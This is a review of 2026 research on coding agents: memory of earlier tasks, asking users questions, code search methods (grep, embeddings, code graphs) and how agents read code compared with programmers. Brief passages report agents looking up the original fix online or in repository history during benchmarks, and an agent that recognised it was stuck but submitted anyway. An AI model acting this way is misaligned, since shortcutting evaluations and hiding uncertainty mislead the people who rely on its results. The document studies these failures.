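The right summary helped, but when the agent had to choose a summary, it picked the right one only about 36% of the time. The gain was eight tasks and the loss was four, so the loss in particular may be due to chance. In a larger test on 376 related tasks, the right summary improved the results of all five models by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

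Some of that gain may not come from experience in the usual sense. For at least 113 of the 376 tasks, the same pull request (a proposed change to the code) resolved both the related issue and the earlier one, so a summary of the earlier work could nearly reveal the answer.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, tried to prevent this. They used only earlier pull requests, and human reviewers removed those that directly revealed the solution. They also blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, because the agent often looked up the original fix when it had open web access. It solved 93% of the tasks with that access and 73% without it. Their agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

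On 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory. With A-Mem, a system that stores notes from earlier work, and a history of related tasks only, it solved 40.4%. The net gain hides a larger movement in both directions:

35.3 + 11.4 (rescued by memory) − 6.3 (lost because of memory) = 40.4

Chen and colleagues found that the losses came mainly from agents reusing a memory without checking whether it still applied. In the refund shop, a note that `by_item.py` handles refunds is correct until someone changes `handlers.json`. After that, an agent that trusts the note will edit dead code, and may do so more confidently than an agent with no notes.

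Full trajectories, by contrast, reduced the average number of steps the agent took, from 185 without memory to 142 with the trajectories of related tasks and 113 with a longer history. Chen and colleagues attribute this to details of how the earlier work was done, which shorter notes tend to leave out. Full trajectories are a little like GazePrinter in that both show a route through the code as well as where it ends. But with them the agent took in 16 to 33 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, compared with about 6 million with A-Mem.

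Choosing what to remember is hard even when useful experience is available. *VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 tasks, each selected because at least one piece of earlier experience had helped a test agent solve it. When four existing memory systems had to find useful experience for three models, 11 of the 12 system-model combinations did no better than the model without memory. Four out of five models scored 1.1 to 4.5 points higher when given the helpful experience directly, but all of those gains were small enough to be chance.

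In an experiment on eight real bugs, Sehgal found that agents given notes that a different model had written in an earlier session identified the file at fault in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for agents that could only search. The difference is large, but the set of bugs is small, and finding the file is only part of fixing a bug.

*CoReMem* (November 2026) tested memory on successive tasks in a repository that kept the changes from each one. It reports 41% more tasks solved per token than without memory, averaged over three models. That figure combines success and token use, so part of the gain may come from runs that used fewer tokens. The most valuable memories referred to a place in the repository or to a check the agent could run. This makes sense given what Chen and colleagues found, because an agent can open the file or run the check to see whether the memory is still correct.

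### Asking for help

At IBM, a team that was willing to help did more than anything else to make a newcomer's start pleasant and efficient. Newcomers who asked questions in person or by phone often learned useful things they hadn't asked about. Agents can ask questions too. Claude Code, for instance, has a tool for asking the user questions.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they need to. They took 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries, and introduced three to five gaps into each. Some gaps were missing values, and others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The answers were not in any file the agent could read. A comparable request in the refund shop would be "offer store credit for late returns", with nothing to show after how many days a return counts as late.

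The agent could call a tool named `ask_human()`. A second language model played the human and supplied the missing information only when the agent asked about one of the gaps. The table gives the results for the programming tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
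| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Much of the large drop in tasks solved follows from the test's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose an agent has a 35% chance of asking about any one gap, independently of the others. With four gaps, it would ask about all of them in about 1.5% of attempts (0.35⁴). With a single gap, it would ask in 35% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 73% of the time. The share of gaps the agents asked about, which is still low, is therefore a better guide to their behaviour than the share of tasks they solved.

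The benchmark also does not show how often everyday tasks contain gaps like these, since Trinh and colleagues put them there on purpose.

The two GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway. On the database queries, it asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could not. Many gaps become visible only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss them.

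Training can help models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question about missing information and a penalty for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model's questions improved, and it solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on either database queries or programming also helped with the other. The four models in the table date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more readily.

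Human newcomers don't always ask questions either, which is partly why Begel's graduates struggled. But in the more supportive IBM teams, mentors regularly asked newcomers how they were getting on, and colleagues could offer suggestions at daily meetings. An agent gets neither kind of help when the user hands it a task and comes back only when it has finished. If the agent has guessed how many days can pass before a return counts as late, the user may not find out until they review the code or a customer complains.

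## How do coding agents search a repository?

Unless it asks its user for help, an agent has to find what it needs in the repository. The model decides what to look for, and the harness determines which search tools it can use. Some tools search the files as they are. Others need a program to build an index, map or graph of the code first, which takes time but can reveal connections that a plain search does not.

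### Text search and file reading

Most coding agents search for text and open the files that match. The standard tools are grep, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text, and ripgrep, a faster program that does the same job. An agent working on the refund issue might proceed like this:

1. It lists the files and sees folders called `refunds`, `pricing` and `legacy`.
2. It searches for "discount" and gets lines from `checkout.py`, `refunds/simple.py`, both copies of `discount.py` and the README.
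3. It opens `simple.py`, the only match in the `refunds` folder, and finds that this handler already applies a discount.
4. That doesn't explain the bug, so it searches for "refund", which also turns up `by_item.py`, `service.py` and `handlers.json`.
5. It opens `service.py`, sees that the program gets its handler from `handlers.json`, and opens that file to learn which handler runs.

An agent that stopped after step 3 might change the rate in `simple.py`, which is dead code.

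Text search works on any text file, so it can find `handlers.json` even though no import leads there. It also needs no preparation and always covers the latest version of the code. But a search for `apply_discount` returns lines from four files without showing which of them the shop uses. The agent has to work that out by opening files and following imports.

*How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two consequences. Agents often find the right file but stop at a line that calls a function, without reaching the function that needs the fix. A small difference in an early search can also send an agent to different files, so two runs on the same task may produce different patches.

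In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they examined searches code with embeddings, the main alternative to matching text. Claude Code (in a source snapshot from March 2026) searches with ripgrep and reads files on demand. Gemini CLI comes with its own copy of ripgrep, and Codex has a file search written in Rust. OpenCode, an open-source harness, also uses ripgrep but returns at most 100 results, so a search for a common name in a large repository may leave out the line the agent needs.

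Barbaste and colleagues suggest that developers avoid embeddings because code changes too quickly for an index to stay current and already has exact names and file paths to search for. These reasons are their interpretation, since source code shows what a harness does but seldom why. Their sample also leaves out some popular products. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built into code editors, such as Cursor, do search an index of embeddings.

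### Embedding search over an index

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things have similar numbers. To search with embeddings, a program splits every file into chunks. An encoder model converts each chunk into an embedding, and the program stores the embeddings in an index. When the agent sends a query, the encoder converts it to an embedding too, and the program returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings.

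Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose they had only two, one for how much a text concerns refunds and one for how much it concerns discounts, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The refund issue might get (0.8, 0.6) and `simple.py` might get (0.6, 0.8). Cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two embeddings are, is then the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which here is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

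| File | Embedding | Similarity to the issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `refunds/simple.py` | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| `refunds/by_item.py` | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| `pricing/discount.py` | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| `legacy/discount.py` | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The search finds `by_item.py` even though that file never mentions a discount. It could also match an issue that shares no words with the code, such as "customers get too much money back". But the dead handler ranks first because it is about both topics, and the two discount files tie. The index may also leave out `handlers.json`. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, indexed only the Python files in its ten main repositories.

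Two of their queries illustrate the trade-off. For the Django query "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", embedding search ranked the right code first, while keyword search did not have it in the first ten results. Keyword search did better on another query, which named the function `simplify_regexp`.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out other weaknesses of similarity search. Splitting a file into chunks can separate a function from the surrounding code that explains it. Similarity search is also poorly suited to following an import or finding a parent class, because these tasks require an exact name. And the program has to update the index whenever the code changes.

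### Aider's ranked map

Aider, an open-source harness, gives the model a ranked map of the repository's functions and classes along with the task. It is the only one of the eleven harnesses with such a map. Aider extracts the names with a parser called tree-sitter, then ranks them by how the code refers to them and by their relevance to the conversation. The map includes as many of the top-ranked names as fit within a fixed limit, 1,024 tokens by default.

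The ranking resembles PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for web pages. A page scores highly if other pages link to it, especially pages that score highly themselves. For files, a reference from one file to another takes the place of a link:

score(X) = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum of score(Y)/L(Y) over every file Y that refers to X)

N is the number of files, L(Y) is the number of files that Y refers to, and d is the damping factor, usually 0.85. With that value, a file's score is the share of time a reader would spend there if they followed a reference 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random file.

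Take three files. A and B both refer to C, and C refers to A. The first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05 for every file, so:

- score(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × score(C)
- score(B) = 0.05
- score(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (score(A) + 0.05)

Substituting the third line into the first gives score(A) = 0.128625 + 0.7225 × score(A), so score(A) is 0.128625/0.2775, or about 0.46. Score(C) is then about 0.49. Only C refers to A, but A scores almost as high as C because C's own score is high. Nothing refers to B, so it stays at the minimum score.

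A map like this shows which parts of a program other parts depend on, but not which code is live and which is dead. If it counted only imports in the refund repository, the two copies of `discount.py` would tie, since each is imported by one file that nothing imports. `by_item.py` would get a low score because the program loads it through a setting rather than an import. Aider's adjustment for the conversation might raise that score, since the issue mentions refunds, but it would raise the score of `simple.py` for the same reason.

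### Symbol lookup and code graphs

A language server is a program that parses code so that an editor can jump from a function's name to its definition or list every place that uses it. An agent can run the same lookups. In the refund repository, a lookup for uses of the `apply_discount` defined in `pricing/discount.py` would return `checkout.py`, and a lookup for uses of the one defined in `legacy/discount.py` would return `simple.py`. A text search would mix the results for the two functions.

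However, a language server would usually miss the link from `service.py` to `by_item.py` because it runs through `handlers.json`. The refund handler with the bug would then look unused, like the old one.

Barbaste and colleagues found that the harnesses OpenCode and Hermes already run language servers, but use them to report errors rather than to search. Agents may also ignore a lookup tool when they have one. In a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, Lin and colleagues offered an agent an optional tool for finding which functions call each other, but the agent mostly kept using grep.

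A code graph stores the links between parts of the code across the whole repository. Its nodes are files, classes and functions, and its edges record which file contains a function, which file imports another, which function calls another and which class inherits from another. An agent can start at one node and follow the edges instead of running a new search for each link.

Lin and colleagues compared LocAgent, which searches a code graph, with Codex, which searches text. Both agents had the same model and limits on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. In 83.2% of the tasks, Codex's first five suggestions included every function that needed a change, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. The agents differ in more than their search method, so the graph may not be the reason LocAgent scored lower.

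In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues tested the value of the links more directly. They kept Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex and wrote the links into the source files as comments, such as a list above a function of the other functions that call it. Codex still searched text, but now found the comments along with the code.

| | Without comments | With comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All functions in the top five, SWE-bench Lite | 83.2% | 85.4% |
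| All functions in the top five, SWE-bench Verified | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Average tool calls, SWE-bench Lite | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Average input tokens, SWE-bench Lite | 406,000 | 446,000 |

The gains are small. On 80 tasks where the two versions suggested different functions, a repair agent fixed 48 bugs with the suggestions from the commented code and 38 with those from the other version. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would raise the fix rate across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by about 2 percentage points. The comments also made the agent more consistent, roughly halving the standard deviation of its accuracy over ten runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

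A fuller version of the comments also recorded where the code used settings and how data moved through it, which covers links like the one between `service.py` and `handlers.json`. These comments helped with 3 of the 274 tasks and 15 of the 500, all involving indirect connections, but they also led the agent to widely used helper functions unrelated to the bug. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent found no more functions overall than it did with the simpler comments, and it used 19% more input tokens.

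### Fixed localisation pipelines

Agentless, a system from 2024, does not let the model choose what to do next. A program calls the model in a fixed order and narrows the search at each stage:

1. The model sees the issue and a list of the repository's files, and chooses the files that look relevant. An embedding search adds others.
2. The program shows the model an outline of those files, with the names of classes and functions but little of the code inside them. The model chooses the parts to examine.
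3. The model reads those parts in full and chooses the lines to edit.
4. The model writes several patches, and the program uses tests to help select one.

This approach uses little compute and is predictable, and Barbaste and colleagues note that Agentless reported results competitive with agents on SWE-bench Lite. However, early mistakes are hard to correct. On the refund issue, the model would probably choose both handlers in the first stage because their paths contain "refunds". Their outlines in the second stage might be nearly identical. If the model had not chosen `handlers.json` in the first stage, no later stage would open it, even if the code in `service.py` pointed to it.

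### Separate search agents

In other systems, the main agent hands the search to a second agent, which runs the searches and reads the files in its own context window, then returns only a short answer. This keeps the main agent's context window from filling up with search results and irrelevant code, which can make a model less accurate.

The search agent can be a smaller model trained for the job. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes one with 14 billion parameters that can search text, match file names and read files. It runs up to eight of these operations at once, for three rounds, and then returns a short list of files. The system adds that list to the prompt of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, before OpenHands starts work.

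The risk is that the main agent sees only what the search agent chooses to report. For the refund issue, the search agent might report that `refunds/simple.py` calculates refunds and applies the discount from `legacy/discount.py`. That describes the code accurately but omits that the shop no longer uses `simple.py`. The main agent doesn't see the search results that might have led it to question the report.

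Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared an agent that used a separate search agent with one that searched an index of embeddings. Both designs answered 720 questions about 15 Python repositories, with each of four models. The agent with the index answered 65.2% correctly, while the two-agent design answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. The largest group of the two-agent design's failures, 41.8%, happened at the hand-off between the agents. Most of these ended in a confident wrong answer with no sign of an error.

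One model accounts for much of the 19-point gap:

| Model | Index of embeddings | Separate search agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% |

Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, the average gap is about 9 points. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the search method from that of the helper, because one agent had an index, the other had text search and a helper, and none had text search without a helper. The agents only answered questions, so the experiment does not show how either design affects edits.

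### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (February 2026) compares search methods on tasks where agents edit code. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Its developers favoured hard tasks, such as those that few earlier agents had solved or that needed changes in several distant parts of the code.

*ContextBench* had experienced developers mark the code necessary for each fix, rather than counting only the files that the human fix changed. They started from the human patch and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. GPT-5 then tried to write a patch using only the marked code. If at least one of about five attempts passed the tests, a second developer removed anything redundant from the selection. If none did, up to two more developers marked the code again from scratch and agreed on a final version. The final selection averages about four files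 and 460 lines per task.

A different correct fix might depend on different code. To check this, the developers compared the code marked for two equivalent patches in each of 82 tasks, and found that it overlapped by 95% on average.

Five agents using GPT-5 attempted a subset of 500 tasks:

| Agent | Main search method | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
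| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-SWE-agent | Ordinary shell commands | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline with embeddings | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special commands for viewing files | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special commands for viewing files | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Code graph | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2% |

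OpenHands retrieved slightly more of the necessary files than Mini-SWE-agent, but 60% of what it retrieved was unnecessary, compared with 29% for Mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands solved nine more of the 500 tasks. *ContextBench* concludes that the more elaborate agents may be over-engineered.

That conclusion is reasonable for cost, but the table does not show that low precision leads to worse patches. Prometheus had the lowest file precision and solved the most tasks. *ContextBench*'s definition of necessary code may also make some useful reading look wasteful. A model given only `by_item.py` and the live `discount.py` could fix the refund bug, so the benchmark's developers might remove `handlers.json` as redundant, although an agent starting from the issue needs it.

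The choice of model made a bigger difference. *ContextBench* also ran four models in Mini-SWE-agent. The table includes its "usage drop", which measures how much of the relevant code an agent found but did not use for the final patch.

| Model | Retrieval steps | Lines per step | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.179 | 47.2% |
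| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.196 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.431 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.435 | 40.2% |

The share of tasks solved varied by about 17 percentage points between models, compared with 6 between agents. The two models with the larger usage drop also solved fewer tasks. *ContextBench* describes the drop as a likely cause, but with only four models, it is equally possible that weaker models are worse at both. It is also hard to know what code a model has used. The agents had to list the code they considered essential before submitting a patch, and this list can omit code that influenced the result.

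All four models are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in December 2026. The comparison between search methods may remain valid for longer, but a stronger model could change that too.

### Text search against indexed search in late 2026

Xue and colleagues asked why embeddings do so well in code search benchmarks when agents manage with grep. They took 1,265 descriptions of code changes in ten Python projects from SWE-bench Verified issues and from pull requests. They scored each search method's ranking of the project's files using nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the needed files are nearer the top of the first ten results.

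For text search, Xue and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Earlier comparisons had often split files into small chunks for BM25 because embeddings need them. When BM25 searched whole files instead, embeddings' lead over BM25 on SWE-bench issues fell from 0.121 to 0.034.

They then had a language model read each description and guess which function names, file names and error messages the code might contain. Adding those guesses to the query put BM25 ahead:

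| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with guessed names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified issues | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests from 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests from 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests from 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

The final lead over embeddings could be due to chance on all three sets of pull requests, but not on the SWE-bench issues. The same guesses helped embeddings much less. Some guesses may have come from memory, since the projects are public.

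This may explain why agents do well with grep. An agent can turn "customers get too much money back" into a search for `refund`, and try another word if that fails. Combining both kinds of search still worked better than either alone, because each found files that the other ranked poorly.

Xue and colleagues also gave one agent different search tools on 96 tasks, using a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. They counted how often the agent edited exactly the same files as the human fix:

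- ordinary shell commands, including grep: 13.5%
- BM25: 16.7%
- embeddings: 14.6%
- a tool that chose between BM25 and embeddings for each query: 17.7%

The differences are at most four tasks and could easily be chance. Changing the model instead, on 30 of the tasks, produced figures ranging from 3.3% to 30%. The patches were not tested, so these figures measure only localisation.

The first attempt at this experiment favoured the shell, which scored 33.3% on 30 tasks, but in eight of the runs the agent had found the human fix in the repository's history. The score fell to 13.3% when the researchers removed the later history, blocked network access and enforced the limits on search tools. Comparisons that leave the history in place can therefore make text search look better than it is.

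Two other studies suggest that the best search tool depends on the model and the material. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models to find files with either grep or a tool that searches by meaning. The models that searched by meaning found files more accurately on both benchmarks and needed fewer turns. Small models may be worse at thinking of search terms, and so gain more from a tool that does not depend on exact words. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) found that grep generally beat embeddings in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. But its 116 questions were about past conversations, which lack the imports and function calls that connect code.

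The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a more elaborate search tool would help a capable model much. Xue and colleagues found that agents that missed many of the needed files had usually settled on a wrong file early and kept editing it.

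## How does an agent's reading compare with a programmer's?

An agent that settles on the wrong file early and keeps editing it looks much like a programmer who interprets every line to fit a first guess. To see how similar they are, researchers need to know what agents do between receiving a task and changing the code, which they learn mainly from trajectories.

### From the task to the first edit

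Most harnesses let the model decide where to look in the codebase. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) covers the source code of 13 agents. In eight of them, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the harness only runs the searches that the model requests.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorted the actions in 120 runs of three older agents into types such as exploring, searching, writing a fix and running tests. About half of OpenHands's actions in the first fifth of a run were exploring or searching. In the last fifth, about three quarters were writing fixes, reproducing the bug or running tests. Half of RepairAgent's actions in the first fifth were already writing fixes or running tests.

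Bouzenia and Pradel then compared sequences of four actions. Successful runs tended to mix exploring, explaining, fixing and testing. Failed runs were repetitive. RepairAgent wrote one fix after another, and OpenHands often searched repeatedly. Only about ten of the 40 runs per agent succeeded, and Bouzenia and Pradel say their analysis does not establish causes. A hard bug could cause both the repetition and the failure. RepairAgent also keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches 40 steps, so its failed runs are bound to be long.

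Newer agents vary a great deal in how many actions they take. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. On 110 tasks from spring 2026, in the same simple harness, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Both used a little under a third of their actions to read files.

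They also found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had task success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests run. When they split a single agent's repeated runs in half, differences that large appeared only 6.4% of the time. Agents therefore read code in different ways, and you can't tell from a benchmark score how a particular agent reads.

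Many models let the user choose how much effort they put into reasoning, and this setting can also change how much an agent reads. Raising it from low to the highest level tested took Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 31.3 actions per task to 54.4, with about 13 of the extra actions spent exploring and reading. The model and the harness stayed the same, so the setting caused the extra reading. This comparison doesn't establish whether extra reading causes better patches.

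### Ada, an agent that only reads

In most studies the agent reads code in order to fix something. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, gave their agent, Ada, nothing to fix. Ada could read code and take notes but could not edit or run anything, and it decided for itself when it understood enough to finish.

Ada ran on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) in six repositories, among them the Python projects Flask, Requests and scikit-learn. It had four kinds of task:

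- describe the architecture
- infer the requirements behind the design
- trace how one feature works
- review the code for risks

Each combination ran under four sets of instructions. The first was ordinary, the second gave Ada a budget of about 12 turns, the third told it to treat its prior knowledge of the project as a weak hint rather than evidence, and the fourth combined the second and third. That makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 runs. In another 24 runs, other models coached Ada as it worked.

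In the main runs, 80.1% of Ada's calls were to two of its seven tools, one that reads a range of lines and one that outlines a file. Ada mostly opened places in the code directly and seldom used the tool built for following connections, which jumps to the definition or the uses of a name. That was the only other tool for looking at code, so the high share for the first two is not very surprising.

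GPT-4o tended to stay with neighbouring lines, while Qwen more often sampled many files. Even two runs with the same model, task and repository could pass through different files. Zhuo and Liu judge that the different routes led to comparable conclusions.

That is true of at most three of the models. A panel of language models rated each conclusion from 1 to 4 on how well it addressed the task. DeepSeek and Qwen both averaged 3.7 and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.0, but GPT-4o averaged only 1.6 despite doing a lot of close reading. These ratings agreed moderately well with a human annotator's. Zhuo and Liu also acknowledge that the models may have reached similar conclusions partly by remembering the projects.

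### Forming and testing hypotheses

In Brooks's theory, a programmer starts with a guess about the program and looks for details that confirm it. Agents often write a similar guess before a tool call, but an observer can't easily tell how long the agent holds that guess.

Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, made the guesses explicit by telling agents to declare a refutable hypothesis about the bug whenever they adopted a new one. In 876 runs the agents made 4,464 declarations, about five per run. Wei then removed the declarations and had an annotator mark where the hypothesis seemed to change. The annotator matched 24 of 40 changes, against 11.5 expected from random placement, so the declarations had some connection with what the agents did.

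A model reviewed the agents' completed work and rated 1,316 of 2,720 stretches, nearly half, as weak or wrong. The faults it checked for included assumptions that the evidence had already contradicted. But these agents formed hypotheses because Wei asked them to. When an agent kept failing, a reviewer model also rejected its current hypothesis and redirected the agent. An agent working alone might revise its hypotheses less often.

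*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) describes a system that generates several possible causes of a bug and assigns a separate agent to investigate each. Tiemens found that people rarely think of many alternatives, and this design would guard against that weakness.

Letovsky's programmers asked questions and revised their conjectures as they read. Bouzenia and Pradel looked for similar behaviour in agents by labelling how each written thought related to the result before it and the action after it. Most of these steps followed sensibly from one another. OpenHands took no account of the previous result in its next thought 2.8% of the time in successful runs and 7.4% in failed ones. Its action did not match the preceding thought 1.0% of the time in successful runs and 3.5% in failed ones.

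In one such mismatch, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

An experiment by Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, comes closer to showing where a run goes wrong. They took failed runs, restored the exact state of the repository and the conversation after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that step, written V. The loss at step t is:

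drop(t) = V(after step t − 1) − V(after step t)

Suppose an agent starts the refund task with a 60% chance of success, which doesn't change after it lists the files. It then opens `simple.py` and mistakes it for the live handler, and its chance falls to 10%. The agent eventually fails, so its chance drops by 0.6 in total, and this step accounts for 0.5 of that, or 83%. No test has failed at this point, so the transcript still looks fine.

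Shen and colleagues applied this method to 47 failed runs by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, using an average of 331 continuations per run. Every run had a point after which they could be fairly confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. The chance clearly rose again after falling in only two runs. This fits the idea that agents get stuck on a wrong explanation, but many runs that recovered would have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. A drop in the chance of success also doesn't show which idea was wrong, and it could come from a bad edit instead.

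### Following scent

The developers in Ko's study searched for code, followed its connections and collected what they expected to need again. Agents also search and follow connections, but they collect differently. A file they have opened stays in the context window until the harness removes it, so they have less reason to return to it than a person who has forgotten the details.

According to information foraging theory, people use cues such as file names to choose where to go next. Ada's routes look compatible with this. Its runs kept returning to a few central files, and in Requests, 14 runs moved directly from `sessions.py` to `adapters.py`. But a model that remembered Requests from training could take the same route without any cue.

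A judge model rated each of Ada's moves from 0, based on prior expectations, to 1, based on something Ada had already seen in the repository. Jumps to definitions and uses scored 0.83, and requests for file outlines only 0.46. These ratings suggest that Ada often chose files because projects of that kind usually have them, but they agreed only weakly with the human annotator's. Soloway and Ehrlich showed that experts rely on conventions in the same way.

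The turn budget does little to test the theory, which predicts longer stays in each file when moving between files takes more effort relative to reading. Reading and moving both used up turns, so the budget did not make moving relatively harder. Ada visited fewer files under the budget, but each model changed its mix of reading and moving differently.

### Reading systematically or as needed

Agents mostly read code as needed, and the programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study were just as selective. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), Claude 3.5 accessed an average of 2.4 files per task, and the other models averaged between 1.7 and 1.9. Ada had no bug to fix but still left large parts of the repositories unread. It read more of the code when it described an architecture than when it traced a feature.

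Littman's study suggested that people who read more before editing do better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides the largest comparable evidence for agents, with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent attempted every task, so the paper could compare successful and failed runs on the same task.

Earlier studies had found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same within each agent, with failures 14% to 112% longer than successes. But on the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

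An agent's failed runs can be longer than its successful ones even if, on the same task, successful runs are longer than failed ones. Suppose a strong agent solves one task in 40 steps and fails a harder one after 60, while a weak agent fails the first task after 30. Run length depends partly on the difficulty of the task and partly on the agent, so it is a poor sign of how well a run is going.

Three other habits were more informative. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that a habit ranks the 19 agents in exactly the order, or the reverse order, of their success:

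| Habit | Correlation with the share of tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps editing | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on testing | +0.50 |

The agents had the same tasks, so task difficulty does not explain these figures, but the strength of the model could. Claude 3 Opus typically edited at once and solved 15% of the tasks, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step to edit and solved almost 80%. The newer model, which is generations ahead, may both read first and write better code. Agents that used Claude 4 Sonnet in different harnesses had the same outcome on 85% to 88% of tasks, which also points to the model. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

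Littman's comparison of programmers has the same weakness. An experiment would have to vary the agent's reading while keeping the model the same. *PAUSE* (2026) describes one intervention, in which the software blocks an agent's first attempt to edit source code and has a planner write a repair plan from what the agent has found so far. Comparing runs with and without the plan would fairly test the effect of planning, but not the effect of reading more.

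Mehtiyev and Assunção also report that how early an agent starts editing does not depend on the size of the change the task requires. This does not show that agents' strategies are fixed, as they conclude, because an agent cannot tell the size of the change in advance. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so they do respond to difficulty once they encounter it.

### Seeing what the code is for

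The programmers Pennington studied understood the order in which statements run before they understood what the program was for. The studies of agents do not measure which kind of understanding comes first, but they show that agents can know where the code is and still misjudge the fix.

Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved even though the human fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. One bug was in matplotlib, a charting library that doubles a figure's resolution internally on high-resolution screens and keeps the original value separately. Saving a figure stored the doubled value, so each time a user saved and reopened it, the resolution doubled again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line human fix restored the original value before saving. The best agent found the file that this fix changed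 and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four display files.

The agent had followed the mechanism but missed that the doubling was intentional. Letovsky and Soloway's programmers made a similar mistake when they explained a line based on the code in front of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to this kind of poor architectural judgement. But some of the tasks may be unfair, since OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited.

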